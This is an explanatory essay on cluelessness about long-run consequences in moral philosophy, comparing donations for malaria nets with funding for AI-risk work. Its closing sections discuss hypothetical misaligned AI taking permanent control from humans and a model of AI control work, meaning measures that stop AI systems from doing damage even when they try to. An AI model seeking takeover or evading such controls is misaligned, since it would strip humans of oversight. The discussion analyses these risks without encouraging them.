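# Cluelessness about long-run effects, and what it implies for global health and AI risk

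## What cluelessness is: Greaves's argument of 2016

In moral philosophy, a person is clueless about two actions when they have no justified view on which has the better total consequences. The problem arises because most of an action's effects lie too far ahead for anyone to foresee, and those effects may matter more in total than the foreseeable ones. The worry goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1903. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gave it its current form in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, which separates a harmless kind of ignorance about the far future from a troubling kind.

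The problem is most pressing for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or time. Their donations fund both global health charities and work to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and money given to one can't go to the other. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that roughly half of this money goes to global health, and about 30%, up from about 20% in 2024, goes to reducing global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI.

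A person can choose well without knowing how an action will turn out. The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will partly cure it, or with B or C. One of B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a perfect cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. Then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

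### Lenman's objection

James Lenman set out the modern form of the objection in 2000, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. He aimed it at consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes the story Lenman used in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone in it except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its total consequences, Richard's act of mercy was a catastrophe, and he had no way of knowing it.

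The story is less unusual than it looks. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places a hundred generations back. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must each fill many places. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler. Lenman concluded that if consequentialism is true, we have almost no idea what we ought to do, and that a moral theory with this implication cannot be right. Greaves thinks the problem also affects other moral theories, since any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

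### Why far effects neither fade nor cancel

Greaves uses the example of a very small act to argue against the reply that effects fade with time. J. J. C. Smart made that reply in 1973, comparing effects to ripples on a pond, and Moore had suggested something similar. If you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road, both of you reach every point on the pavement at a slightly different time for the rest of the day, and you delay or hurry many other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child exists. Everything that child does, in place of what the other possible child would have done, is then an effect of your stopping. The number of people whose identity depends on your stopping grows with each generation.

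If the far effects stay large, the good ones offset the bad only in part. We can model each far effect as a step of +1 or −1, equally likely to be either and independent of the others. If S is the sum of n such steps, its average is zero, but the average of S² is n, because each step squared is 1 and the products of different steps average out to zero. The typical distance of S from zero therefore grows in proportion to the square root of n, from about 80 for 10,000 steps to about 800 for a million. The net effect shrinks as a fraction of the number of steps but grows without limit in absolute terms, and the absolute size is what we have to compare with the fixed benefit of one safe crossing. Greaves concludes that, for any two actions, we can never justify being much more than 50% confident that a particular one will in fact turn out better.

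This reasoning assumes a deterministic world, in which each action leads to exactly one future. Shiller argues that if the world contains enough real chance, effects do dissipate. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck does not change the odds of the next draw if someone shuffles before drawing, and two thousand years of chance events may shuffle history similarly. Without Angie there would have been no Hitler, but the probability of somebody just like him might have been about the same. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek (2024) goes further and doubts that there is any fact about what would have happened if one had acted differently.

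Neither point helps much if a person is trying to choose by consequences. Shiller's argument works only if the futures that an action leaves open resemble a random sample of those that were open before. That is believable for stopping at a kerb, but much less believable for an action with a systematic tendency, such as one that increases the population.

### Simple cluelessness and the principle of indifference

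Greaves accepts Lenman's claim about actual consequences but denies that it is a problem, because sensible people act on expected value. Helping the old lady might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. Every such story that begins with helping her has an exact and equally plausible counterpart that begins with not helping her. If each story has probability p and the dictator would do harm D, the two together contribute −pD + pD = 0 to the difference in expected value between the actions, however large D is. The difference that remains is the benefit of her crossing safely. This is simple cluelessness, in which we don't know the far effects, but they could as easily follow from either action. They therefore cancel in expectation, though they almost never cancel in fact.

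Giving both stories the same probability depends on a principle of indifference, and Lenman replied that no such principle is true. In its unrestricted form, the principle requires equal credence, or degree of belief, in each of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The principle contradicts itself here, because it gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are red and not red, but 1/5 if they are red, green, blue, yellow and something else.

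One could say that the principle does not apply to the book, because neither way of dividing up the colours is natural. But this reply fails for continuous quantities, which can be divided in several natural ways that give different answers. Suppose a cube's side is somewhere between 0 and 2 centimetres. The chance that it is under 1 centimetre is one in two if you spread your belief evenly over the possible lengths, but one in eight if you spread it evenly over the possible volumes.

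Many philosophers of probability have given up on indifference for this reason. Greaves keeps a narrower principle, on which two possibilities deserve equal credence when every reason for one is exactly mirrored by a reason for the other. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state this restriction in general, and the claim that the road-crossing case satisfies it rests on intuition. The argument for keeping the principle anyway is that someone who abandoned indifference altogether would have no reason to give an unexamined coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads. They also couldn't follow a doctor's advice about what a test result means, because turning data into probabilities requires a starting probability, usually one that treats the possibilities as equally likely.

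The medical example is weaker than the coin example, because it presupposes a Bayesian view of statistics and because the data from a large trial outweigh most prior beliefs anyway. The coin example is enough to make the case. Elinor Mason had argued similarly in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in practical reasoning.

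Joanna Burch-Brown offers consequentialists a different response in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014). She argues that even if nobody can trace the results of a single act, we can have good statistical reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. This helps when the known tendencies favor the same act, but the troubling cases are those in which they conflict.

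### Complex cluelessness

A choice between actions A and B involves complex cluelessness, in Greaves's account, when it meets three conditions:

1. Some of our reasons suggest that A has substantially better far effects, through a systematic tendency and not by accident.
2. Other reasons suggest the same of B.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

The main example is a donation for malaria nets, which saves children and so may change the size of the population, for better or worse.

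Symmetry fails here because the reasons on each side are of different kinds. Moving your hand to the left might disturb the air in a way that leads to a hurricane in Bangladesh, then an uprising, then democratic reforms, but keeping your hand still might do all of that too, and for the same reasons. The case for thinking the world is overpopulated, however, can't be turned into the case for thinking it is underpopulated by swapping the names of the actions. Greaves also points out that no plausible principle requires equal confidence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

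A rough guess at the probabilities would not resolve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a possible effect is very large, a small change in its probability makes a large change in expected value. If the effect is worth a million lives, changing its probability by one in a hundred thousand changes the expected value by ten lives. Few people could claim to estimate probabilities that precisely for the next few centuries.

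According to Greaves, this kind of ignorance changes what people do. Many who would otherwise give a large share of their income to charity hold back, and others give less than they might, in case the money is wasted or does harm. Some give anyway but feel uneasy.

### Imprecise credences

A sceptic can say that the unease has no rational basis. On the orthodox Bayesian view, each of us settles on a probability for every relevant possibility, by whatever means, and the expected values follow. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but tentatively explores another model, in which the evidence is too poor to single out one probability and a rational person has imprecise credences. A set of probability functions, called the person's representor, represents these credences instead of a single function. It contains every function that the evidence supports as strongly as any other.

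Suppose that the far effects of a donation will be worth either +100 or −100, that the direct benefit is worth 5, and that the probability functions in your representor give the good result a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value of donating then ranges from −15 to +25, while the expected value of keeping the money is zero. Donating is better according to some of the functions and worse according to others, and nothing else in your evidence settles which of them to use.

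A liberal rule for choosing in that position, closely related to what the literature calls the maximality rule, permits any action unless every function in the representor ranks some other action above it. Both donating and not donating are permissible under this rule, so you have to pick arbitrarily. Greaves thinks this fails to explain the donor's discomfort. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, but most of us would just take one and think no more about it. If cluelessness were only the freedom to pick arbitrarily, a donor should feel just as relaxed.

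A stricter rule forbids an action if another ranks above it on even one function, so here both options are wrong. This rule does no better, because if both options are equally wrong, you may as well pick one arbitrarily. Greaves sees more promise in a rule that makes it indeterminate whether either action is permissible. Under that rule, you want to do what is permissible and have to do something definite, but no definite fact settles which action is permissible.

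The liberal rule may deserve a little more credit than this, because it does separate cluelessness from a tie. A handful of extra hay in one bale gives the ass a reason to choose it, but adding 1 to the value of donating only moves the range to −14 to +26, which still doesn't settle whether to donate. The rule leaves open why this difference should make cluelessness uncomfortable. In slides for a talk on the same material, Greaves tries out a simpler explanation, that the donor's arbitrary choice is uncomfortable because something important depends on it.

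### Everyday choices and Yim's objection

Greaves ends by doubting her diagnosis. A government deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools has good arguments on each side and no agreed way of weighing them, as does a person choosing a degree, a job or whether to have children. These choices meet the three conditions, yet most people make them without feeling deeply paralysed, and we would worry about someone who could not. Either paralysis is a mistake for would-be donors too, or something other than the three conditions causes it.

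This is a serious problem for the argument as an account of a feeling, but the lack of a feeling is poor evidence that people have a justified view of the consequences. Someone choosing a job is usually not trying to bring about the best total future and can be content with a choice that serves more immediate aims, whereas a donor who gives money solely to do the most good has no other aim to satisfy. That difference would explain why the problem feels worse in charity, but it does not show that the problem is limited to charity.

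Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes. The old lady who is helped across the road, for example, may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism. Helping her could then lead, by a systematic route, to the same donations that served as the example of complex cluelessness.

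The story does break the symmetry. The mirror-image story, in which the grandchildren grow up more generous because a stranger walked past, is plainly less believable. But breaking the symmetry is not enough for complex cluelessness, since a slight tendency towards kindness could just be a slight extra reason to help. Complex cluelessness arises only if the later donations have distant effects of unknown sign, and those effects are still large enough to matter after we discount them for the small chance that the chain holds. Suppose the crossing is worth 1, and the expected value of the later donations lies anywhere between −10 million and +10 million. If the chance that helping leads to those donations is one in a million, the chain contributes between −10 and +10, which could outweigh the crossing. If the chance is one in a billion, the chain contributes between −0.01 and +0.01, and helping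 is still clearly better. Nobody knows which probability is nearer the truth.

Yim is therefore right that we cannot sort actions into simple and complex by how trivial they are. But we can still sort their effects. Effects with an exact counterpart on the other side cancel out of the expected value, and the rest remain. A single action can have both kinds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes, the defence of indifference then achieves less than it first appears to, because choices with perfectly symmetrical evidence may not be the normal case.

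## What cluelessness does to the case for malaria nets

The direct case for malaria nets is about as strong as any in charity. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, rates the evidence for nets as "exceptionally strong". Its *Our Top Charities* lists costs of about $6 per net and $5,500 per life saved, averaged over the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation from 2022 to 2024. Across all its programmes, GiveWell (2026) expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save 86,000 lives, or one for roughly every $5,000.

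Donors are committing a lot of money on the basis of these estimates. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026), a large grantmaker, announced its biggest grant, $276 million given jointly with GiveWell for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100 granted. The full cost per death prevented is higher, because the grant covers only about 30% of distribution costs, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*. In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced another $2 billion from Coefficient Giving for malaria alone.

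The estimates leave out almost everything that happens to later generations.

### From a child's survival to the far future

Saving a child adds one person to the population, but the parents may then have fewer children. A couple who want two children and whose first two survive have no reason to try for a third, and parents who rely on their children in old age need fewer extra births once they expect each child to live. A mother whose baby dies stops breastfeeding and can conceive again sooner, so saving the baby delays the next birth. But a woman free of malaria is more likely to carry a pregnancy to term, which increases births.

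Roodman (2014), in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, reviewed the evidence on how far a fall in births offsets the lives saved. The results vary enormously:

| Evidence | Births averted per death averted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between developing countries | 2 to 5 | Births also affect deaths |
| 20 mostly richer countries, 1900–2000 | 0.8, over a generation | Shows what follows what, not what causes it |
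| Families in Uttar Pradesh, India, 1963–99 | 0.37 to 0.52 | Shows what follows what, not what causes it |
| Families in northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | 0 | Incomplete study |
| Sri Lanka after the near-eradication of malaria in the 1940s | Births rose | Effect on lifetime births unclear |

Roodman distrusts the large figures in the first row because a woman who has fewer children also has fewer who can die. He concludes that where women have about two children each, parents avert nearly one birth for every child saved, so the population hardly changes. In places like Niger and Mali, where couples do little to limit births, they avert more like a third to a half of a birth per child saved, so saving 100 children adds 50 to 67 people in the short run. African women had about 4.9 children on average in 2005–10, which suggests that lower fertility only partly offsets the lives saved by most nets.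 James Shelton (2014), in *Taking Exception. Reduced mortality leads to population growth*, also argues that the fall in births comes too late to prevent substantial growth.

Joshua Wilde and colleagues (2020) later studied the nets themselves, using their rapid spread across sub-Saharan Africa from the mid-2000s. Child mortality fell, but births rose for one to three years after a distribution and then declined. The early rise fits the Sri Lankan evidence. A donor can therefore be fairly confident that nets add people over the next few decades, but much less confident about the next few centuries. Roodman expects even the exceptional countries to move to small families eventually, and lower child mortality may speed this up.

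Even if donors knew the size of the change in population, they would still have to decide whether it was good. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen collects evidence on both sides in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). More people put more strain on land and wildlife, and in 2007 a group of British parliamentarians warned that population growth in the poorest countries was putting the UN's development goals out of reach. But larger populations have historically been associated with faster technical innovation, and the disasters that writers predicted in the 1960s and 1970s have mostly not happened. People also disagree about whether extra lives worth living are good in themselves. If they are, a larger population can be better even when the average person is slightly worse off.

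The evidence on whether controlling malaria speeds up economic growth is also mixed. Children who escape the disease develop better, and some economists infer that whole countries grow faster as a result, but others dispute this. Faster growth could pay for better government and cleaner technology, or it could increase pollution and bring dangerous technology sooner.

The political effects are even harder to measure. In *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, Clough (2015) worries that charities operating alongside state services may weaken them and make governments less accountable to the poor. Greaves told students in an October 2020 talk that this could happen because people who get health care from a foreign charity may put less pressure on their own government to provide it. A trial that compares households with and without nets would not detect this.

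There is evidence that something similar can happen. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) studies the arrival of a large foreign charity that offered basic health care. In 39% of the villages that already had a government health worker, the charity hired that worker away. Villagers there became less likely to get care from anyone, and infant mortality rose. In a 2026 commentary, Koch and Klop argue that net programmes also draw staff out of the public sector and shift costs onto governments, about $47,000 for every $1 million spent on nets in Uganda.

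The Ugandan result may not carry over to nets. That charity competed with the state for the same workers, whereas a net campaign usually runs through the government's own malaria programme. GiveWell expects that without its grant, the Congo's national programme would have left out many provinces. In such a case, nets might even strengthen the public service.

All these changes could slightly alter humanity's chance of survival, and nobody knows in which direction. Even very small changes matter if the future could contain many people. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is 10⁻⁸, so the estimate implies that 10⁸ / 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake.

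### The maximality rule and Make-A-Wish

Mogensen applies this to the choice between donating to provide malaria nets and donating to Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. One boy who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, wrote that effective altruists know that "saving a life is better than making a wish come ...". Mogensen thinks this is true only if all else is equal, and the indirect effects of the two donations are not equal.

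The argument uses the maximality rule, which ranks one action above another only if it has higher expected value on every probability function in your representor. Mogensen argues that our evidence about the far future is so thin that a reasonable representor will include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good than the Against Malaria Foundation's nets. If so, donors who care only about the total good and follow the rule need not prefer either charity to the other.

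Suppose, purely for illustration, that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life and that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. Suppose also that your representor allows the donation to raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to 10⁻¹⁵, compared with giving the money to Make-A-Wish. The long-run effects are then worth up to 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 lives either way. Adding the life saved gives a total between −9 and +11 lives. This range includes zero, so the rule gives you no preference between the two charities.

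It is not extravagant to assume that one donation changes the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵. The $2 billion promised for malaria equals about 364,000 such donations, at $5,500 per life saved. If their effects simply add up, together they would change the risk by about one in three billion. To be sure that nets do more good than harm, you would have to rule out even a one-in-27-billion increase in the risk from this $2 billion.

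This result depends on assuming a vast future and real doubt about the direction of the effect. If only 10¹⁰ lives were at stake, roughly the number of people alive today, the far effects would amount to a hundred-thousandth of a life, and nets would clearly be the better choice. They would also be the better choice if your uncertainty were lopsided. If the donation might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ but could raise it by no more than 10⁻¹⁷, for example, the total would range from 0.9 to 11 lives saved.

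Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that a representor must be this wide. One proposed rule, that your credences should cover every objective chance your evidence leaves open, has a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The chance of heads could be almost anything, yet your credence in heads should be exactly one half. There is no agreed replacement for the rule, so Mogensen appeals to the intuition that our evidence about the far future is ambiguous enough to justify a representor this wide. He expects the same to hold for GiveWell's other top charities. Yet he is "inclined to believe" that effective altruists' usual rankings are right, though he says he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

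The rule itself is open to doubt once there are more than two options. Add a family planning charity to the illustration, and suppose that it does as much direct good as nets and has exactly the opposite far effects:

| | If nets help the far future | If nets harm the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | +11 | −9 |
| Family planning | −9 | +11 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 0 |

Make-A-Wish is never the best choice, but the maximality rule permits it because neither of the other charities beats it in both columns. A stricter rule that permits only actions that are best on at least one function would forbid giving to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen accepts this, but doubts whether we know of a family planning programme that reliably slows population growth without side effects. In any case, the stricter rule would not settle the donor's choice between family planning and nets.

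### Four ways to respond

In her 2020 talk, Greaves first considers the suggestion that charity evaluators should refine their analysis. GiveWell has done this. Its 2012 calculation for nets counted little more than the deaths prevented among children under five. By 2020 it also counted non-fatal malaria, stillbirths, other diseases and savings on treatment, and it made deductions for lost immunity and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves applauds the work but thinks it barely extends what we know. A saved child may gain 60 years of life, but any change in population could continue through thousands of generations, and the analysis covers almost none of that.

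Another response is to give up on trying to do the most good. Greaves understands the attraction. She used to give only £10 or £20 a month because she worried that aid did not work, and she became willing to give about a tenth of her salary after a student told her about GiveWell. Someone who loses confidence that their donations do good might reasonably wonder why they are not paying off their mortgage instead. Greaves hopes that this is the wrong conclusion. The maximality rule permits keeping the money but does not recommend it, because keeping it also has long-run effects that we can't judge.

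A bolder donor could estimate every effect of nets, including how they would change the population in each future century and how good or bad that would be. Greaves is deeply uncomfortable with this approach because the inputs would be arbitrary. She might guess that a larger population is good and spend a fifth of her salary on increasing it, knowing that she could just as well have guessed the opposite. If another donor did guess the opposite, their donations would cancel out, and both would have done better to fund a third cause they agreed on.

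Greaves rejects the response of ignoring whatever we cannot estimate and acting on the rest, because distant effects matter as much as near ones. She compares it to searching under a lamppost because the light is better there. If you knew that pressing a button would set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years, you would have overwhelming reason not to press it. This example is a good objection to the view that distance in time makes harm unimportant, but a weaker one to a donor who would count the explosion and ignore only effects whose direction is unknown. Philosophers have since tried to turn that donor's policy into an exact rule. Greaves leans towards a fifth response, funding work aimed directly at the long-term future.

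### Should credences be precise?

In the main reply to Mogensen, Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, argues that a person can be deeply uncertain and still give a single best guess, as long as they also keep track of how fragile it is. A credence is fragile if more thought or evidence would probably change it a lot, and resilient otherwise. On this view, simple cluelessness is resilient uncertainty. A thousand years of study would not tell you which way to wave your hand to prevent hurricanes, so you can stop thinking about it. Complex cluelessness is fragile uncertainty about questions we could make some progress on, such as whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future.

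Lewis's best guess is that nets also beat Make-A-Wish in the long run, mainly because communities that lose fewer children tend to do better and because growth in poor countries probably helps. The guess is weak, but Lewis thinks a weak guess is enough if you have to choose now. If you can wait, studying the long-run questions is a better use of your time than refining the count of deaths averted.

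Lewis's evidence that such guesses are worth something is his forecasting record. In December 2017, knowing little about the politics of the 27 countries involved, he put a 10% chance on another EU country scheduling a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. None did. Over many such questions, his Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast, averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.5 on this version of the scale. A person who refused to name a probability would have passed up bets that were worth taking.

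This shows that quick, precise guesses can beat chance over a year or so. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so over centuries, because forecasters learn from questions that resolve, and no question about the effect of nets on the year 3000 has resolved. In the illustration, if the best guess is that a donation lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, the donation is worth 1.1 lives. If the best guess is that it raises the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the donation is worth −1. Lewis may be right that one of these guesses is slightly better than the other, but nobody has shown that people can tell which.

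Lewis also makes the good objection that evidence may never narrow a wide representor. If you start with every possible bias for a coin, then after any number of tosses some function in your set will still give heads almost any probability. Careful studies showing that nets increase the population might likewise fail to change the functions that respond least to evidence. You could exclude those functions at the start, but then you would need to justify your cutoff.

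The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argued that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down free money. As Mogensen sets out the case, someone offers you two bets in quick succession on a claim H, and you know in advance that both are coming. The first pays $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The second pays $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true. Taking both leaves you $5 better off whether or not H is true.

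If p is your probability for H, the first bet is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10, and the second is worth 15 − 25p. The first is worth taking whenever p is above 0.4 and the second whenever p is below 0.6, so a person with a precise credence always takes at least one. But suppose your credence in H runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Each bet is then worth between −$5 and +$10, and the maximality rule lets you refuse the first and then the second, even though taking both would have guaranteed you $5.

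One answer is to judge the plan as a whole. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every function, so a person who foresees the two offers can rule out refusing both. But Mogensen notes that, on this view, a series of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is permissible. Another answer is to change the rule and choose the action whose worst expected value is highest. Someone who follows that rule and reasons backwards from the second bet will take both. But they must then act as if the most pessimistic function were always correct, and Mogensen doubts that rationality requires this.

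Judging whole plans could also help donors. In the table above, a donor who funds both nets and family planning gets +11 − 9 = +2 in either column, which beats giving nothing on every function. A comment on the published version of Greaves's talk suggests this pairing, but the commenter doesn't know what would offset the economic effects of nets. The pairing works in the table only because the two charities' far effects are exact opposites there. Real charities also affect growth and politics, and those effects are unlikely to offset each other.

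The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a blunter objection in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper. If the argument works, it seems to put the Against Malaria Foundation on a par with an imaginary For Malaria Foundation that spreads the disease. Chappell thinks this is surely false, and that we should therefore reject the intuition about wide representors that leads to it. The illustration does have this implication. A charity whose effects were the exact reverse of the nets' would be worth between −11 and +9 lives. The advantage of nets over it would then run from −18 to +22 lives, so the maximality rule would favor neither.

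In reply, Mogensen agreed that one of the premises is probably false, but suspected the maximality rule rather than the width of the representor. On this view, the evidence does allow probability functions on which nets do harm, but the maximality rule gives them too much weight. Another participant pointed out that a real charity that spread malaria would do extra damage simply by setting out to kill people. Chappell replied that we can imagine a case without that extra damage. But much of our certainty that spreading malaria is monstrous comes from the wrongness of killing children, whatever happens in the far future. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to let the maximality rule alone decide how we act, but weaker evidence that we know which charity has the better total consequences.

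## Whether work on AI risk escapes the problem

Greaves's preferred response to cluelessness is to "go longtermist", which means funding work intended to improve the far future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should largely decide what we prioritize. Greaves tentatively concludes that cluelessness supports longtermism, though critics often treat it as an objection because no trial can measure effects over a thousand years. She argues that if we look for work designed to have good long-run effects, instead of relying on the unplanned effects of bed nets, we may find some where it is clearer whether those effects are good or bad. Her examples are reducing the risk of early human extinction and improving political institutions that will last a long time.

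Work on AI risk fits this description. If advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control from humans, making that less likely affects the far future directly and intentionally. Bed nets affect it mainly through birth rates, economic growth and politics.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) argue that imprecise credences do not undermine their case, because no reasonable representor would include a probability function on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. That floor is too low to show that AI work is better than nets. At $5,500 per life, nets save about 0.018 lives per $100, so a function on which AI work saves 0.005 lives would be above the floor and still favor nets. Greaves and MacAskill presumably believe that every reasonable function gives a far higher number. But they also have to rule out negative numbers,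 and their critics think that some reasonable functions give one.

Mogensen points out that we have no good evidence that attempts to shape the far future achieve their aims, and that we won't get any soon. He suggests that hardly anyone thought of deliberately improving civilization's future before Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Godwin, so even the oldest attempts are little more than two centuries old. We have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in fields where we can check them.

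Greaves's talk illustrates why checking matters with PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped water while children played on them. Donors spent millions of dollars on thousands of them across Africa, but they turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. One commenter on the talk says they often can't tell longtermist projects apart from PlayPumps, because the feedback is too poor to show whether the projects do more good than harm. We can check some parts of AI risk work within months, such as whether a monitoring tool catches a model that misbehaves, but we can't check whether catching it makes the next thousand years go better.

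### Why larger stakes do not settle the sign

Assume again that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a $5,500 grant for AI risk work might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹ or raise it by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, depending on which function in your representor you use. The grant is then worth between −3 million lives (10¹⁶ × −3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and +10 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹). The same money spent on nets was worth between −9 and +11 lives. The maximality rule does not favor either option, because nets are better on the functions where the grant does harm.

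Assuming a bigger future does not make it any clearer whether the grant does more good than harm. With 10²⁰ lives at stake, the grant is worth between −30 billion and +100 billion lives.

The stakes matter a great deal once the sign of the effect is clear. If the grant cut the risk by at least 10⁻¹² on every function in the representor, it would be worth at least 10,000 lives and would beat nets. Even a guaranteed cut of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, worth 20 lives, would be enough. Someone who favors AI work therefore only has to show that it does at least slightly more good than harm on every reasonable view, and the dispute is about whether anyone can show this.

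### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that nobody can. Mogensen relied on intuition to argue that a representor should be wide. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, offers reasons. Unawareness is being unable to list, or to describe in detail, many of the outcomes that matter. In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated the argument with three premises:

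1. To prefer one action to another because of its total consequences, you need grounds for expecting it to have the higher expected value, at least in a loose sense. It is not enough that a rule of thumb favors it.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such grounds. You should not give the actions precise expected values, and you should not force yourself to make a best guess either.
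3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

If all three are true, total consequences never justify preferring one action to another. Other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, can still do so.

The third premise is the boldest, and DiGiovanni supports it partly by pointing to how vague our categories are. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. One reasonable function might give these futures weights of 80% and 20%, and another might reverse them. We could split the categories further, but even ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 kinds of future, each still vague.

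It is hard to estimate the outcomes that nobody has thought of from the ones we know, because the known ones are not a random sample. People may notice more reasons for acting if they like to act, or more dangers if they are cautious, and everyone hears mostly the ideas that circulate among their friends. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. If you realise that this could help misaligned AIs win human sympathy and so take over, you might suspect that you have missed other dangers too, but it is very unclear how much more pessimistic you should become.

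In the 2025 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does. In both cases we lack information about the possible outcomes but can still weigh them against each other. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say exactly what the outcomes are. That overstates the contrast, since a patient choosing a treatment can't describe every outcome exactly either. The missing detail is a problem only if it could change the decision.

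### A model of AI control

DiGiovanni tests this on AI control, methods for preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to. The work might backfire by speeding up AI development or by making companies complacent about whether their models are misaligned. It could also attract people who would have reduced the risk more effectively by doing something else, or change the race between developers in a way that leads to a war with new weapons.

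The model divides the long-run future into four possibilities. In the first three, one group's values become permanent and its civilization then spreads into space.

| Whose values last | Change in probability due to the work, in percentage points | Value of that future |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
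| Any other outcome | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the work is the change in each future's probability times that future's value, added up. Suppose the work makes rogue AI 2 points less likely, benevolent humans 1 point more likely, malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely and other outcomes 0.9 points more likely. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is:

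−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. The work then does harm even though it makes an AI takeover less likely, because humans would create a less valuable future than the AI would.

The sign of the net effect can also change when the humans' future is the better one. In DiGiovanni's second pair of cases, the work accidentally makes rogue AI half a percentage point more likely instead of less likely, and the net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. In the third pair, the work makes rogue AI 0.2 percentage points less likely, as intended. But if most of that probability goes to other bad outcomes, such as a catastrophic war, rather than to the benevolent future, the net effect falls from +0.0010 to −0.0003.

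DiGiovanni admits to making the numbers up, and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Taking the midpoint of every range gives a net effect of about +0.0019, but this doesn't show that the work is good on balance, because the midpoints depend on invented endpoints.

With ranges this wide, the model was almost bound to produce both positive and negative results, so it illustrates the third premise without supporting it. It is more useful as a list of what a supporter of AI control has to defend: that a future run by humans would probably be better than one run by rogue AI, that the work makes a takeover less likely, and that it doesn't make other disasters more likely by enough to matter. Many people who work on AI risk think they have good reasons to believe all of this. DiGiovanni replies that they have reasons on both sides and no non-arbitrary way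 to weigh them.

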